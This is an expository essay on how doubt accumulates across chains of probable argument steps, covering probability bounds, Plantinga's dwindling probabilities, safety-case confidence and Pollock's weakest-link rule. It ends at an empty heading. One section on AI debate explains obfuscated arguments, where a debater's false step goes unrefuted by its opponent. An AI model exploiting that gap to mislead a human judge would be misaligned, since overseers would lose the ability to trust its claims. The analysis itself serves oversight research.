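# How Uncertainty Compounds Along Long Chains of Probable Argument Steps

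## Steps, chains and the arithmetic of joined probabilities

Adding uncertain claims to a set lowers the probability that they are all true, an effect called conjunctive dilution. It matters wherever a conclusion depends on many claims, as in a long proof, a criminal prosecution or an engineer's case that an aircraft is safe to fly. A reader may find every claim in such an argument likely and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

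Suppose an argument has ten steps, all of them necessary, and each has a 90 percent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, so that learning whether one holds does not change the odds on the others, the probability that all ten hold is 0.9^10, or about 0.349. At least one step is wrong about two times in three. With seven such steps the probability that all hold is 0.478, a little worse than a coin toss, and with 22 it is 0.098. Yet 90 percent is a respectable level of confidence for a claim about history or economics, and a reader checking one step at a time would probably not object to any of them.

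For ten independent steps to hold together with 90 percent probability, each must hold with probability of about 0.9895 (the tenth root of 0.9). With a hundred steps, the figure rises to about 0.9989, which is a high standard even for arithmetic. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) looked at how often people make mistakes in simple calculations when mistakes are dangerous. They cited hospital studies that put drug dose errors at roughly 1 to 2 percent. For people who write risk assessments, they thought one mistake per thousand simple calculations was a reasonable guess. At that rate, a hundred independent calculations would all be correct with probability 0.905.

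### Premises and inferences

A step can be a premise, a statement the argument starts from, or an inference, a move from some statements to another. Either can be wrong. In a deductively valid argument the inferences are beyond doubt, because the conclusion cannot be false if all the premises are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives this example: if it rains tomorrow I will get wet, it will rain tomorrow, so I will get wet. Any doubt about getting wet comes from doubt about the two premises. Few arguments outside mathematics are like this. "Support for the law is high in the three towns we surveyed, so it is high across the country" can have a true premise and a false conclusion, and someone who checked only the premise would miss the weaker step, the inference.

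Safety engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A method named *Assurance 2.0* (2020) attaches a "side-claim" to each inference, stating that the material below it is enough to support the claim above. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers. The main claim in that part is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it: one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case, and one to switch the system off. Together with four side-claims, these make seven components, and each needs about 99.3 percent confidence for the main claim to reach 95 percent. Barrett and colleagues thought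 that level would be extremely difficult to reach for any of the claims involved, and the seven-day claim is only a fragment of a much larger case.

### Chains and convergent support

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps is appropriate only if the conclusion needs every step, as in a chain. In convergent support, several separate reasons back one claim, and any of them could establish it alone. A chain of ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely to be sound, holds with a probability of about 0.349. If ten independent reasons are each 90 percent likely to be sound and each sufficient if sound, the probability that all of them fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, so the claim is nearly certain. Mistaking one structure for the other therefore leads to a far larger error than misjudging the individual probabilities would.

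Argument structures are hard to tell apart in ordinary prose. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, trace the vocabulary back to the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, who in 1950 separated convergent arguments from serial ones, where one conclusion becomes the reason for the next. Later writers added linked arguments, whose premises support the conclusion only in combination. A chain, as the term is used here, may contain both serial and linked parts. Yu and Zenker discuss the argument that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet, his hair is plastered down and he is wearing goggles. This looks convergent, with three reasons for one conclusion. They object that the usual tests require an analyst to estimate how much support would remain if one premise were removed. The analyst can do that only after judging the argument's strength,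 but the structural analysis was supposed to prepare for that judgment.

The swimmer example also shows a problem with the one-in-ten-billion figure, which assumes that the reasons are independent. A garden hose would explain both the wet suit and the wet hair. Two reasons that can fail from the same cause give weaker support than two independent ones, and everyday convergent arguments contain many such pairs.

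Some cases fall in between. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If 66 papers support it, 17 of them would have to be wrong for the claim to lose its majority. If exactly 50 do, one wrong paper is enough, so the argument is a chain of 50 steps even though it looks like a vote. If each paper independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, the probability that all 50 are right is about half of one percent.

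### When steps depend on one another

Independence is a strong assumption, and the general rule does without it. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. The usual definition is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which rearranges to

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Applying the same rearrangement to a third claim, then a fourth, gives the chain rule:

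P(S1 and S2 and … and Sn) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) × … × P(Sn | all earlier steps).

Ord and colleagues used the chain rule to break down the probability that a scientific risk estimate is sound. They multiplied the probability that the background theory is adequate, the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, and the probability that the calculations are correct. The model's probability is conditional on the theory because the model derives from it. They did not make the calculations' probability conditional, because someone can calculate correctly from a bad model.

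The phrase "each step is 90 percent likely" can mean two things. A mathematician who checks a ten-line proof in order, asking how likely each line is to hold given everything above it, produces conditional probabilities. If each is 0.9, the joint probability is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.349, whether or not the steps are independent. An editor who sends ten claims to ten specialists, each of whom sees only one claim, gets standalone probabilities, which do not determine the joint probability. For example, if each claim is 90 percent likely by itself, but each one after the first rises to 99 percent once the earlier ones are known to hold, the joint probability is 0.9 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.82.

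### The limits that always hold

Standalone figures still confine the joint probability to a range. The upper limit is the probability of the least probable step, because all ten steps can hold only if that step holds.

The lower limit can be derived from each step's doubt, meaning its chance of being wrong. For two steps, the chance that at least one is wrong equals the sum of their doubts minus the chance that both are wrong, which the sum counts twice. So it is at most the sum of the doubts. Treating the pair as a single item and adding a third step extends this result to three steps, and repeating the process extends it to any number. The chance of at least one error is therefore no more than the sum of all the doubts, and the joint probability is no less than 1 minus that sum. Gabbay and Rodrigues (2015), in *Probabilistic Argumentation. An Equational Approach*, prove both limits in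 this way for any number of claims. Barrett and colleagues are mistaken to list independence among the assumptions behind the lower limit, because the derivation doesn't use it. The chance of at least one error equals the sum of the doubts when no two steps can fail together, and uncertain steps that can never fail together are not independent.

For the ten-step argument, the lower limit is 1 − (10 × 0.1) = 0 and the upper limit is 0.9. Neither can be tightened without more information. An argument about a lottery with ten tickets and one certain winner reaches the lower limit if its steps are "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on. Each step is 90 percent likely, but all ten cannot be true together. An argument reaches the upper limit if all ten steps come from one witness who is either right about everything (90 percent) or wrong about everything.

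The weakest-link rule gives a chain the probability of its least certain step, which is always the upper limit of this range. Read as a joint probability, that result assumes the most favourable dependence possible, although the philosopher John Pollock defended the rule on other grounds. Subtracting the sum of doubts from 1 gives the lower limit. The product rule multiplies the steps' probabilities. When the steps are independent, its result must fall within the range, because the limits cover every possible form of dependence as well as independence.

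| Steps at 90 percent each | 1 minus sum of doubts (0 if negative) | Product, if independent | Least certain step | Needed per independent step for a joint 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.478 | 0.90 | 0.9851 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.90 | 0.9895 |
| 22 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.90 | 0.9952 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.90 | 0.9989 |

The size of the doubts strongly affects how much the choice of method matters. If the probability of each of the ten steps rises to 99 percent, the lower limit becomes 0.90, the product 0.904 and the weakest link 0.99. Multiplying the probabilities and adding the doubts now give nearly the same result, but the weakest-link figure still leaves a doubt of only 1 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the other two.

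### From the chain to its conclusion

The numbers so far are probabilities that every step holds. The conclusion can be true even if a step fails. For example, a doctor may read the wrong patient's scan and still name the right disease.

Let x be the probability that all the steps hold, y the probability of the conclusion if they do, and t the probability of the conclusion if at least one step fails. Then

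P(conclusion) = xy + (1 − x)t.

Since t can be anything from 0 to 1, the conclusion's probability lies between xy and xy + 1 − x. *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens* (Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio, 2017) derives the same limits for a single uncertain premise and a single uncertain inference. If the ten steps already include the inferences, y is 1, and the conclusion of the independent ten-step argument has a probability between 0.349 and 1. A conclusion that would be unlikely without the argument, with t at 0.1, has a probability of 0.41. One that would be as likely as not, with t at 0.5, has a probability of 0.67.

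So 0.349 is a floor for the conclusion's probability, and a judge who reports it as the probability itself is assuming that t is zero. That is roughly right when the conclusion is a specific and surprising claim that nobody would entertain without the argument, because t is then close to zero. More often the judge has to estimate t. Ord and colleagues, who use the same formula for the risk of catastrophe, found this generally harder than estimating the chance that the argument is flawed. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion raises the floor. If two independent ten-step chains each have a joint probability of 0.349, the probability that at least one holds is 0.58.

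### AI debate and the unrefuted argument

One proposal for supervising AI systems puts long arguments of this sort in front of a judge who cannot check them in full. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a judge, typically a human who knows less than either, picks the winner. In the versions that matter here, one debater splits its claim into subclaims that are together meant to establish it (a decomposition). The opponent picks a subclaim it considers false, the first debater splits that one in turn, and so on until they reach a leaf, a subclaim small enough for the judge to rule on directly. The judge therefore sees only one path through a tree that may be enormous. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a debater with a false claim gets caught somewhere along the way.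 Researchers have begun to train models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra turn of rebuttal brought a deliberately weakened judge nearly up to the accuracy that a stronger judge reached without it.

All of this relies on the opponent having a flaw to point at. Irving and colleagues noticed that arguments built from many uncertain points fit the scheme awkwardly, and suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. Suppose a debater correctly assigns 90 percent confidence to each step of the ten-step argument. The opponent has no overstatement to attack, so every step survives. Or suppose that one step is false and neither debater can tell which. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls this an obfuscated argument, and again every step survives.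 In both cases the argument is unrefuted, meaning that no opponent has shown any particular step to be false, but the joint probability of its steps may be 0.9, 0.349 or zero. The judge still has to decide how much credit to give the conclusion.

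## The case for multiplying probabilities or adding doubts

Probabilists hold that the risk of error accumulates over an argument, so a conclusion can be improbable even if it follows validly from premises that are each probable. This conflicts with the natural idea that someone who correctly deduces a conclusion from justified beliefs must be justified in believing it.

Probability starts to fall at the second step of an argument. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2009), in *Is There a Viable Account of Well-Founded Belief?*, gives the example of someone who hears from Suzy that an object looks red and concludes that it is red. If Suzy's word makes it 99 percent likely that the object looks red, and an object that looks red is 99 percent likely to be red, multiplying gives the conclusion a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. If justified belief requires a probability of 99 percent, the person is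 justified in believing that the object looks red but not in believing, on that basis, that it is red.

### Adams's limit on a conclusion's uncertainty

The American philosopher Ernest Adams defined a statement's uncertainty as 1 minus its probability. He proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The proof builds on the lower limit on joint probability, which implies that the chance of at least one premise being false is no greater than that sum. A valid argument's conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the same limit applies to the conclusion's uncertainty.

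If a valid argument has two premises, each 95 percent probable, its conclusion is at least 90 percent probable. For a conclusion drawn from ten premises to be at least 95 percent probable, it is enough that the doubt about each premise is no more than 0.5 percent. If the premises were known to be independent, that limit would rise only to about 0.51 percent. Most of the practical appeal of adding doubts is that, when doubts are small, it removes the need to assume independence while requiring only slightly more certainty about each premise.

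Adams and Howard Levine tightened the limit in 1975 for arguments that don't need all their premises. In an argument from p, q and r to the conclusion "p, and also q or r", the conclusion requires p but only one of q and r. The doubt of p therefore counts in full, while the doubts of q and r count half. If p has a doubt of 0.02 and the other two have 0.1 each, the plain sum is 0.22 and the tighter limit is 0.12. The general rule divides each premise's doubt by the size of the smallest group that includes it and meets two conditions: removing the whole group would break the argument, and removing only some of its members would not.

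In a chain, removing any one step breaks the argument, so every doubt counts in full. Ten reasons that could each support the conclusion alone form a single group of ten, and if each has a doubt of 0.1, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.1. Adams's limit stays at 0.1 however many such reasons there are, because it does not assume that they are independent.

### An author who expects a mistake

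In 1965 the logician David Makinson described the preface paradox. An author has checked every sentence of a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that some mistakes no doubt remain. Both attitudes seem sensible, yet the sentences and the preface cannot all be true.

Suppose a book makes 1,000 claims, each 99.9 percent likely to be right. If the claims are independent, the probability that the book contains no mistakes is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 0.37. The author should then be about 63 percent confident that the book contains an error, and can consistently remain 99.9 percent confident of each claim. For the author to be 95 percent confident of the whole book, each claim would need to have at most about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being wrong, and most authors can't be that accurate.

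Mistakes often come in clusters, which greatly changes the probability that a book has no errors. Suppose the 1,000 claims come from 100 sources, ten from each, and each source's claims are either all right or all wrong. The average number of errors per book is still one, but the probability of a book without errors is now 0.999 to the hundredth power, or about 0.90, because the errors are concentrated in fewer books.

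A probabilist who counts any belief above some threshold of probability as justified has to reject a principle that Lasonen-Aarnio calls Justification Closure: if someone is justified in believing each of several premises and competently deduces a conclusion from them, the belief in the conclusion is justified too. On the probabilist's view, the author is justified in believing each of the book's 1,000 sentences but not their conjunction, although the deduction is trivial and no one can say at which sentence it went wrong. Probabilists accept this because the alternative looks worse to them. If closure held, the author could conjoin the sentences and become justified in believing that the book is flawless, without having checked anything further.

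### Plantinga's six probabilities

The best-known dispute over multiplied steps concerns the historical case for Christianity. Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, argued in his book *Revelation* that publicly available evidence supports the central Christian doctrines. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher who is also a Christian, thought such arguments were too weak to support belief. In *Why Necessary?*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he rebuilt the argument as a series of claims and estimated the probability of each one given background knowledge and all the earlier claims, trying to err on the generous side.

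| Claim | Plantinga's estimate, given the claims above it |
|---|---|
| God exists | at least 0.9 |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings could sensibly be extended to the central doctrines | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of those teachings to the central doctrines is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

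The lower ends of these ranges multiply to 0.21. The midpoints, with the first figure kept at 0.9, give about 0.35, nearly the same as ten independent steps at 90 percent each. Even the upper ends, with God's existence treated as certain, give only 0.58.

The number of steps is partly Plantinga's choice. He supported the last claim with five more, about Jesus founding a church that God has preserved from error and that teaches the doctrines. To keep things simple, he gave the first four a joint probability of 1 and put all the doubt into the fifth. A less generous critic could have given each of the five a probability below 1.

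Plantinga calls the general lesson the principle of dwindling probabilities. A person may argue that God probably exists, then treat God's existence as a known fact in the next step. This drops the doubt about the first claim from the calculation, when the claim's probability should have been multiplied in. Plantinga illustrates the error with a die. Someone who adds "it won't be 1", "it won't be 2" and so on to what they know, because each is probable, will conclude that the die will land on no face.

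Plantinga also said that the product is only a minimum for the conclusion's probability. He thought it "ludicrous" to assign real numbers to claims like these, and used them only to keep vague estimates roughly in line with the rules of probability. He concluded that someone with only the historical case to go on should be agnostic.

### When evidence arrives along the way

Swinburne (2001), in *Plantinga on warrant*, replied that he had given the historical evidence about Jesus only a little weight when he earlier judged God's existence "more probable than not". He thought that using this evidence more fully would offset much of the dwindling in probability. He admitted that *Revelation* had not set out the stages of the argument clearly enough, and that perhaps he had not been clear about them himself.

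Timothy McGrew (2004) gave the more precise diagnosis in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* As Lydia McGrew (2018) summarises it in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, Plantinga confused a prior probability (a claim's probability before some piece of evidence comes in) with a posterior one (a claim's probability afterwards). "A and B" can't be more probable than A on the same evidence, but it can easily be more probable on a larger body of evidence than A was on a smaller one.

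In Lydia McGrew's own example, a woman who has never heard of Croatia receives an email from Ante Tiric, who says he lives there. Suppose that beforehand she would have given a 5 percent chance that Croatians exist, and one chance in 10,000 that a Croatian named Ante Tiric would write to her. If the email was certain to arrive if he wrote it and had one chance in a million of arriving otherwise, then after reading it she should be about 99 percent confident that he exists and wrote to her. This detailed claim is now far more probable than the vague claim "there are Croatians" was before the email. The probability of the vague claim has also risen, to at least 99 percent, because Ante cannot be a Croatian unless there are Croatians.

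Swinburne adopted this structure in later work. His *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, taken from a 2004 paper, describes an argument that starts by giving God's existence a probability of one half on general evidence, then adds historical evidence. Swinburne claims that, on all this evidence, God's existence, the Incarnation and the Resurrection are together more than 50 percent probable. He says this depends entirely on the historical evidence being very improbable if there is no God. The disagreement is best examined at that claim, and it has little to do with the number of steps.

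Plantinga made two concessions. In *Rationality and public evidence* (2001), he allowed that the public evidence might be good enough to justify a wager like Pascal's, in which a person commits to the Christian way of life in the hope that it leads somewhere. He still denied that the evidence could support full belief, for which he set a very high standard. When a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.9, he wrote, a clear thinker believes that rain is very likely, but not that it will rain. The philosopher William Lane Craig reports the second concession in *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities* (2020). According to Craig, Plantinga agreed with Timothy McGrew's analysis and said that his objection applied only to Swinburne's original version of the argument.

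McGrew's correction may change Plantinga's result very little. Plantinga described his background knowledge as "historical and otherwise", and if it includes all the evidence, his multiplication is valid. The correction then applies to the first estimate, which ought to take the historical evidence into account. But Plantinga had already set that estimate at 0.9, far above the "more probable than not" that he found in Swinburne. Raising it to certainty would lift his midpoint result only from about 0.35 to 0.38. A defender of the historical case therefore has to show that the later estimates are also too low, or that the doctrines could be true by some other route. Swinburne argued for both. For example, God might have endorsed the church's teaching without endorsing the extension of Jesus's own teaching, and the probability of that route must be added to the total.

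The rule about fixed evidence still holds, and in 2009 Thomas Crisp tried to rebuild the objection on it. If the Resurrection was a supernatural act, it requires some god, so on the final evidence it cannot be more probable than the existence of a god. Crisp thought the historical evidence was hardly more likely if there is a god than if there is not. Even if it were twice as likely, that would raise a starting probability of 0.5 only to 0.67, and the Resurrection could be no more probable than that. Lydia McGrew accepts this limit but disputes Crisp's estimate of how strongly the evidence favors a god. Evidence with one chance in a thousand of appearing if there is a god, and one in a million if there is not, would raise 0.5 to 0.999, even though it was improbable either way. Historians would have to judge whether the evidence is nearly that strong, and Crisp tried to settle the question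 without going into the details.

### Long arguments that do not dwindle much

Swinburne also objected that Plantinga's reasoning would count against any long argument in history or science, where people do reach very probable conclusions. His example is a box of 100 widgets, from which someone draws 90 at random and finds that they are all red. Swinburne suggests 0.9 as a reasonable probability that the remaining ten are all red. Yet this is a chain of ten steps, one for each remaining widget, and the steps must average almost 0.99 for their product to reach 0.9.

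Laplace's rule of succession supports his conclusion. It treats every possible proportion of red widgets as equally likely beforehand. After n out of n widgets have been red, the probability that the next is red is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The ten factors therefore rise from 91/92, 92/93 and so on up to 100/101, because each further red widget makes the next slightly more likely to be red. Most of the terms cancel when the factors are multiplied, so the product is 91/101, or 0.901.

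Craig makes a similar objection with Cygnus X-1, an object that most astronomers take to be a black hole. He lists six hypotheses behind that judgment, including general relativity and the estimate of the object's mass, and says that if each were 90 percent probable, their combined probability would soon fall too low for any scientist to reasonably accept the conclusion. Their product is 0.53. Since astronomers are more confident than that, Craig infers that something must be wrong with the method. The simpler explanation is that 90 percent is too low for general relativity, and for several of the other hypotheses given the earlier ones. Swinburne's widget example also relies on the product rule, since he gets his 0.9 by multiplying. Both examples show the danger of multiplying estimates that are too low, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, but neither shows that the product rule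 is wrong.

### Adding doubts in safety engineering

Unlike philosophers, a regulator reviewing an assurance case (a safety case that may also cover security or reliability) cannot leave this dispute open. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the computer scientists behind the Assurance 2.0 method, estimate confidence in such a case by adding up the doubts about its claims. To multiply probabilities, engineers would need either independent claims or a probability for each claim conditional on the others. They seldom have the data for conditional probabilities, and they seldom have grounds to assume independence, since the same team using the same simulator may have produced the evidence for half the claims. Addition requires only the doubt about each claim, and if it errs, it does so on the side of caution by overstating the total doubt.

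Imagine a case for the software that controls a train's brakes, with these doubts:

| Claim | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The engineers have identified every hazard | 0.010 |
| The design deals with each identified hazard | 0.005 |
| The code carries out the design correctly | 0.002 |
| The hardware behaves as specified | 0.003 |
| Side-claim: these four are enough to make the brakes safe | 0.010 |

The doubts add up to 0.030, so confidence in the main claim is at least 0.97. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.9703 if the claims are independent. If the simulator misrepresents wet rails, the claims about the hazards and the design are likely to fail together. The product would then have to be recalculated, but 0.97 would still be a valid minimum. The sum also shows where more work would help most. If the regulator wants 0.98, the engineers have to remove 0.010 of doubt, and eliminating all doubt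 about the code and hardware would remove only half of that. They would do better to halve the doubts about the list of hazards and the side-claim.

This works well for five claims. But in an assurance case with 200 claims at 99.9 percent each, the minimum probability that all of them are true is 0.80, and the probability is only 0.82 even if the claims are independent. Few regulators would be happy with that, though each claim looks excellent. But the brakes may still work if one of the 200 claims about them is false, so a regulator who rejected every case with a low minimum would turn away many safe systems.

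In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence in a case cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They say reviewers should first judge whether the argument is sound when read as a logical proof, and should look for objections to it and record how the developers resolved them. They use probabilities as a further check.

There was good reason not to rely on the numbers alone. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, which are graphs that specify how the probability of each claim depends on others. Five used Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, in which evidence can count for a claim, count against it, or leave the matter open.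 The other two used different approaches. Proponents usually supported a method with a single illustration in which it gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered these illustrations, reran the calculations, and found implausible results for all 12 methods. In some altered cases, missing or contrary evidence on an important point made little difference to confidence in the main claim because there was so much favourable evidence elsewhere.

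Averaging confidence across steps can hide a serious weakness in one of them. If an analyst has 99 percent confidence that each of nine hazards is under control and no confidence that the tenth is, the average is 0.89, which is high for a system that may well kill someone. Adding the doubts or multiplying the probabilities avoids this problem. The doubts total more than 1, so the minimum probability that all ten hazards are under control is zero, and multiplying also gives zero.

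Graydon and Holloway's wider complaint, that hardly anyone had checked such methods by controlled experiment or against the history of real systems, applies to adding doubts too. Adding doubts is cautious only about how they combine. If an engineer assigns a doubt of 0.001 to a kind of claim that turns out false one time in 50, the calculated minimum probability of the conclusion will be too high, and careful addition won't reveal the error. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system goes into service.

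### Whether the steps hold enough information

Lasonen-Aarnio objects to probabilistic scoring even when every estimate is accurate. She pictures a person's reasoning as a graph in which beliefs are the nodes and inferences are the links, each with a strength. Many philosophers think a belief's justification should depend only on its own branch of the graph, meaning the strengths of the beliefs and inferences it rests on and any reasons that count against them. But calculating the joint probability of two premises requires the probability of one given the other as well as their separate strengths, and the graph does not include that conditional probability.

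One remedy is to assume that claims are independent unless there is a reason not to. Lasonen-Aarnio responds with the example of two claims, that it will snow and that the temperature will be below freezing. Each makes the other more likely, so multiplying their probabilities understates the probability that both are true.

A second remedy is to take the missing figure from general background probabilities. Suppose that of 100 typical winter days, 30 have frost, 10 have snow and 9 have both. One forecast makes frost 80 percent likely tomorrow, and a separate forecast makes snow 80 percent likely. Starting from frost, the probability of both is 0.8 × 9/30, or 0.24. Starting from snow, it is 0.8 × 9/10, or 0.72. The order of two premises shouldn't matter, and the first answer is impossible, since two claims at 80 percent must both hold with a probability of at least 0.6. Lasonen-Aarnio explains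 that the calculation from frost goes wrong because it ignores the forecast of snow. She also considers first updating the background probabilities on all the evidence, but the same problem can recur because the strengths in the graph need not match the updated probabilities.

A probabilist can reply that people often do have the conditional probabilities. Plantinga estimated each of his six claims assuming the earlier ones were true, so he could correctly multiply his estimates. This reply works, but it makes the scoring much harder. At the tenth step of an argument, a person has to judge how likely a claim is assuming nine others are true. The score also then depends on that person's wider opinions about how the claims are related, which the people Lasonen-Aarnio is addressing wanted to keep out.

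Adding doubts avoids the problem because it uses only each premise's own strength. It also handles another of her examples, in which someone believes p with a strength of 0.9 and deduces "p or not p" from it. A single-premise deduction passes on the strength of its premise, so the conclusion gets 0.9, although it is a logical truth and ought to get 1. This result is absurd if 0.9 is meant to be the degree to which the belief is justified, but harmless if 0.9 is only a minimum.

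But a minimum can be too low to be useful. For the ten-step argument it is zero, and without conditional estimates the probabilist cannot guarantee anything higher. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that those who want a score to depend on the steps alone would do better with the weakest-link rule, although she has objections to that rule too.

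## The case for judging a chain by its weakest link

John Pollock, an American philosopher who designed the reasoning program OSCAR, thought it a mistake to treat the strength of an argument as a probability. Under his weakest-link rule, an argument is as strong as its weakest step, however many steps it has. The ten-step argument with independent steps therefore scores 0.9, although the probability that all its steps hold is only 0.349.

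Everyone agrees that an argument is at most as strong as its weakest link, since a chain can't be more probable than its least probable step. People often mean only this by the maxim. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who used the maxim to warn that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. Someone who multiplies probabilities can agree with Kane. Pollock's distinctive claim is that an argument is also no weaker than its weakest link.

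### A hundred measurements and a girder

In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) imagined 100 independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is about 0.37. If justification worked like probability, nobody could be justified in drawing a conclusion from all 100. Yet an engineer will readily use 100 independent measurements to deduce the right size for a bridge girder. Pollock concluded that justification does not work like probability, and that conclusions deduced from justified beliefs are themselves justified, however many premises they use.

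This leads quickly to the minimum rule. How strong a belief must be to count as justified depends on the setting, so suppose the threshold is 0.99. All hundred measurements meet it, so the conclusion must too, and its strength is at least 0.99. But the conclusion depends on every measurement, so it can't be better supported than any one of them, and its strength is at most 0.99. It is therefore exactly 0.99, the strength of the weakest premise.

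So far the rule covers only deduction, but most everyday arguments use defeasible reasons, which support a conclusion but can lose their force when more information arrives. For example, an object's red appearance is a defeasible reason to think it is red, because red lighting could make a white object look the same. Pollock extended the rule to such reasons by turning each one into a conditional. A reasoner supposes that the object looks red, infers defeasibly that it is red, and then drops the supposition, keeping the conditional "if it looks red, it is red". This conditional depends on no premises, so its strength can come only from the reason itself. The reasoner then adds the premise that the object does look red and deduces that it is red.

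Treating every defeasible step this way turns the whole argument into a deduction from its premises and a set of conditionals, and under Pollock's rule the conclusion is as strong as the weakest of them. In the earlier example of Suzy's report, where both strengths were 0.99, the conclusion therefore has a strength of 0.99 instead of 0.9801.

### Why the girder fits

The bridge example is persuasive because engineers are confident in their girders, but the way measurement errors cancel explains that confidence without the weakest-link principle. Suppose a girder's length is the sum of 100 measured lengths, with independent errors that follow a normal curve and have a standard deviation of 1 mm. Each measurement has a 99 percent chance of being within about 2.6 mm of the truth, and the chance that all 100 are is 0.37, as in Pollock's example. But some measurements are too long and others too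 short, so the errors largely cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only 10 mm. It will therefore be within about 26 mm of the truth 99 percent of the time. If the joints allow 26 mm of adjustment, the girder will almost certainly fit, even though at least one measurement is probably off by more than 2.6 mm.

The engineer can therefore trust the girder without believing that every measurement is within its tolerance. In the earlier formula for a conclusion's probability, t is the chance that the conclusion is true even if a step fails, and here t is close to 1. So the engineer's confidence in the girder is not evidence that deduction preserves justification.

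The arithmetic also explains why engineers worry about their instruments. If a stretched tape makes every length read 1 mm short, each measurement still has about a 94 percent chance of being within 2.6 mm of the truth, so a score based only on the worst measurement would barely change. But the errors no longer cancel, and the total is likely to be about 100 mm out.

Other arguments have no such tolerance. A genealogist might trace a line of fathers through 100 generations and be 99 percent sure of each link, independently of the others. The probability that the whole line is correct is again 0.37, but here one wrong father means that every earlier name belongs to someone else's line. It would be odd to be 99 percent confident in the ancestor at the top of that tree. Pollock's rule handles both cases the same way, but its result seems right only for the engineer.

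### Pollock's argument from speed

In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, Pollock also objected to the probability model because it gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. If degrees of justification were probabilities, mathematicians would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem long before Andrew Wiles proved it. This is a serious objection to the idea that degrees of justification obey all the laws of probability, but it does not show how to combine ten uncertain claims about history, which involve no unproved theorem.

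His argument from speed bears more directly on chains. He thought that the mind assigns strengths to beliefs in the background, much as it turns light on the retina into a visible scene, and that it must do so fast enough to keep up with reasoning. Multiplying is safe only if the reasoner can tell which claims are independent. If someone infers both "P and Q" and "Q and P" and then joins them, the score should not fall, because the two claims are equivalent. A reasoner who multiplies would have to recognise such equivalences to avoid lowering the score, while one who takes the minimum would not. No procedure can recognise them for every pair of claims in the logic of "all" and "some", and although one exists for the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not", it can take extremely long.

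This is a good argument against multiplying, but not against adding doubts, which does not require independence either. If two of the premises were the same claim in different words, adding their doubts would give a score that is too low but still a valid minimum. Speed alone is therefore no reason to prefer Pollock's rule to adding doubts.

Pollock himself made an exception for induction. Each new robin someone sees walking rather than hopping gives them a better reason to conclude that all robins walk. Pollock thought even poorly supported observations could strengthen the generalisation, so it might end up better justified than some of them.

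### Why separate reasons do not add up

Pollock held that two separate, undefeated arguments for the same conclusion support it only as strongly as the better one does alone. On his view, the ten independent reasons that earlier made a claim nearly certain would leave it at 0.9.

Pollock's defence starts from testimony. If Brown and Smith both say that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, the news seems more credible than if only one of them had said it. Pollock explained this without adding the two reasons together. People know roughly how often a report is true when two speakers agree on it, and that knowledge gives them a single, stronger reason to believe it. But in a community where speakers back each other up only when they are lying, a second report would make the news less credible.

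A medical example in Pollock's later paper is a harder case for him. Herman's symptoms make it 60 percent likely that he is lactose intolerant. A positive result on one test alone would raise that to 70 percent, and on another alone to 75 percent, but nobody has studied patients who test positive on both. Pollock conceded that most people would think two positive results a better reason than one. If the tests err independently, both in people with the condition and in people without it, Bayes's rule puts the probability at 82 percent. If both tests react to the same substance, the second result may add almost nothing. Pollock still defended taking the maximum, because a rule that gave credit for extra arguments would need a way to tell new arguments from reworded old ones, and he thought no quick procedure could do this. That is a reason for caution when nobody knows how the tests are related,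 but when doctors do know, taking the maximum ignores evidence they have.

### Plausibility and possibility

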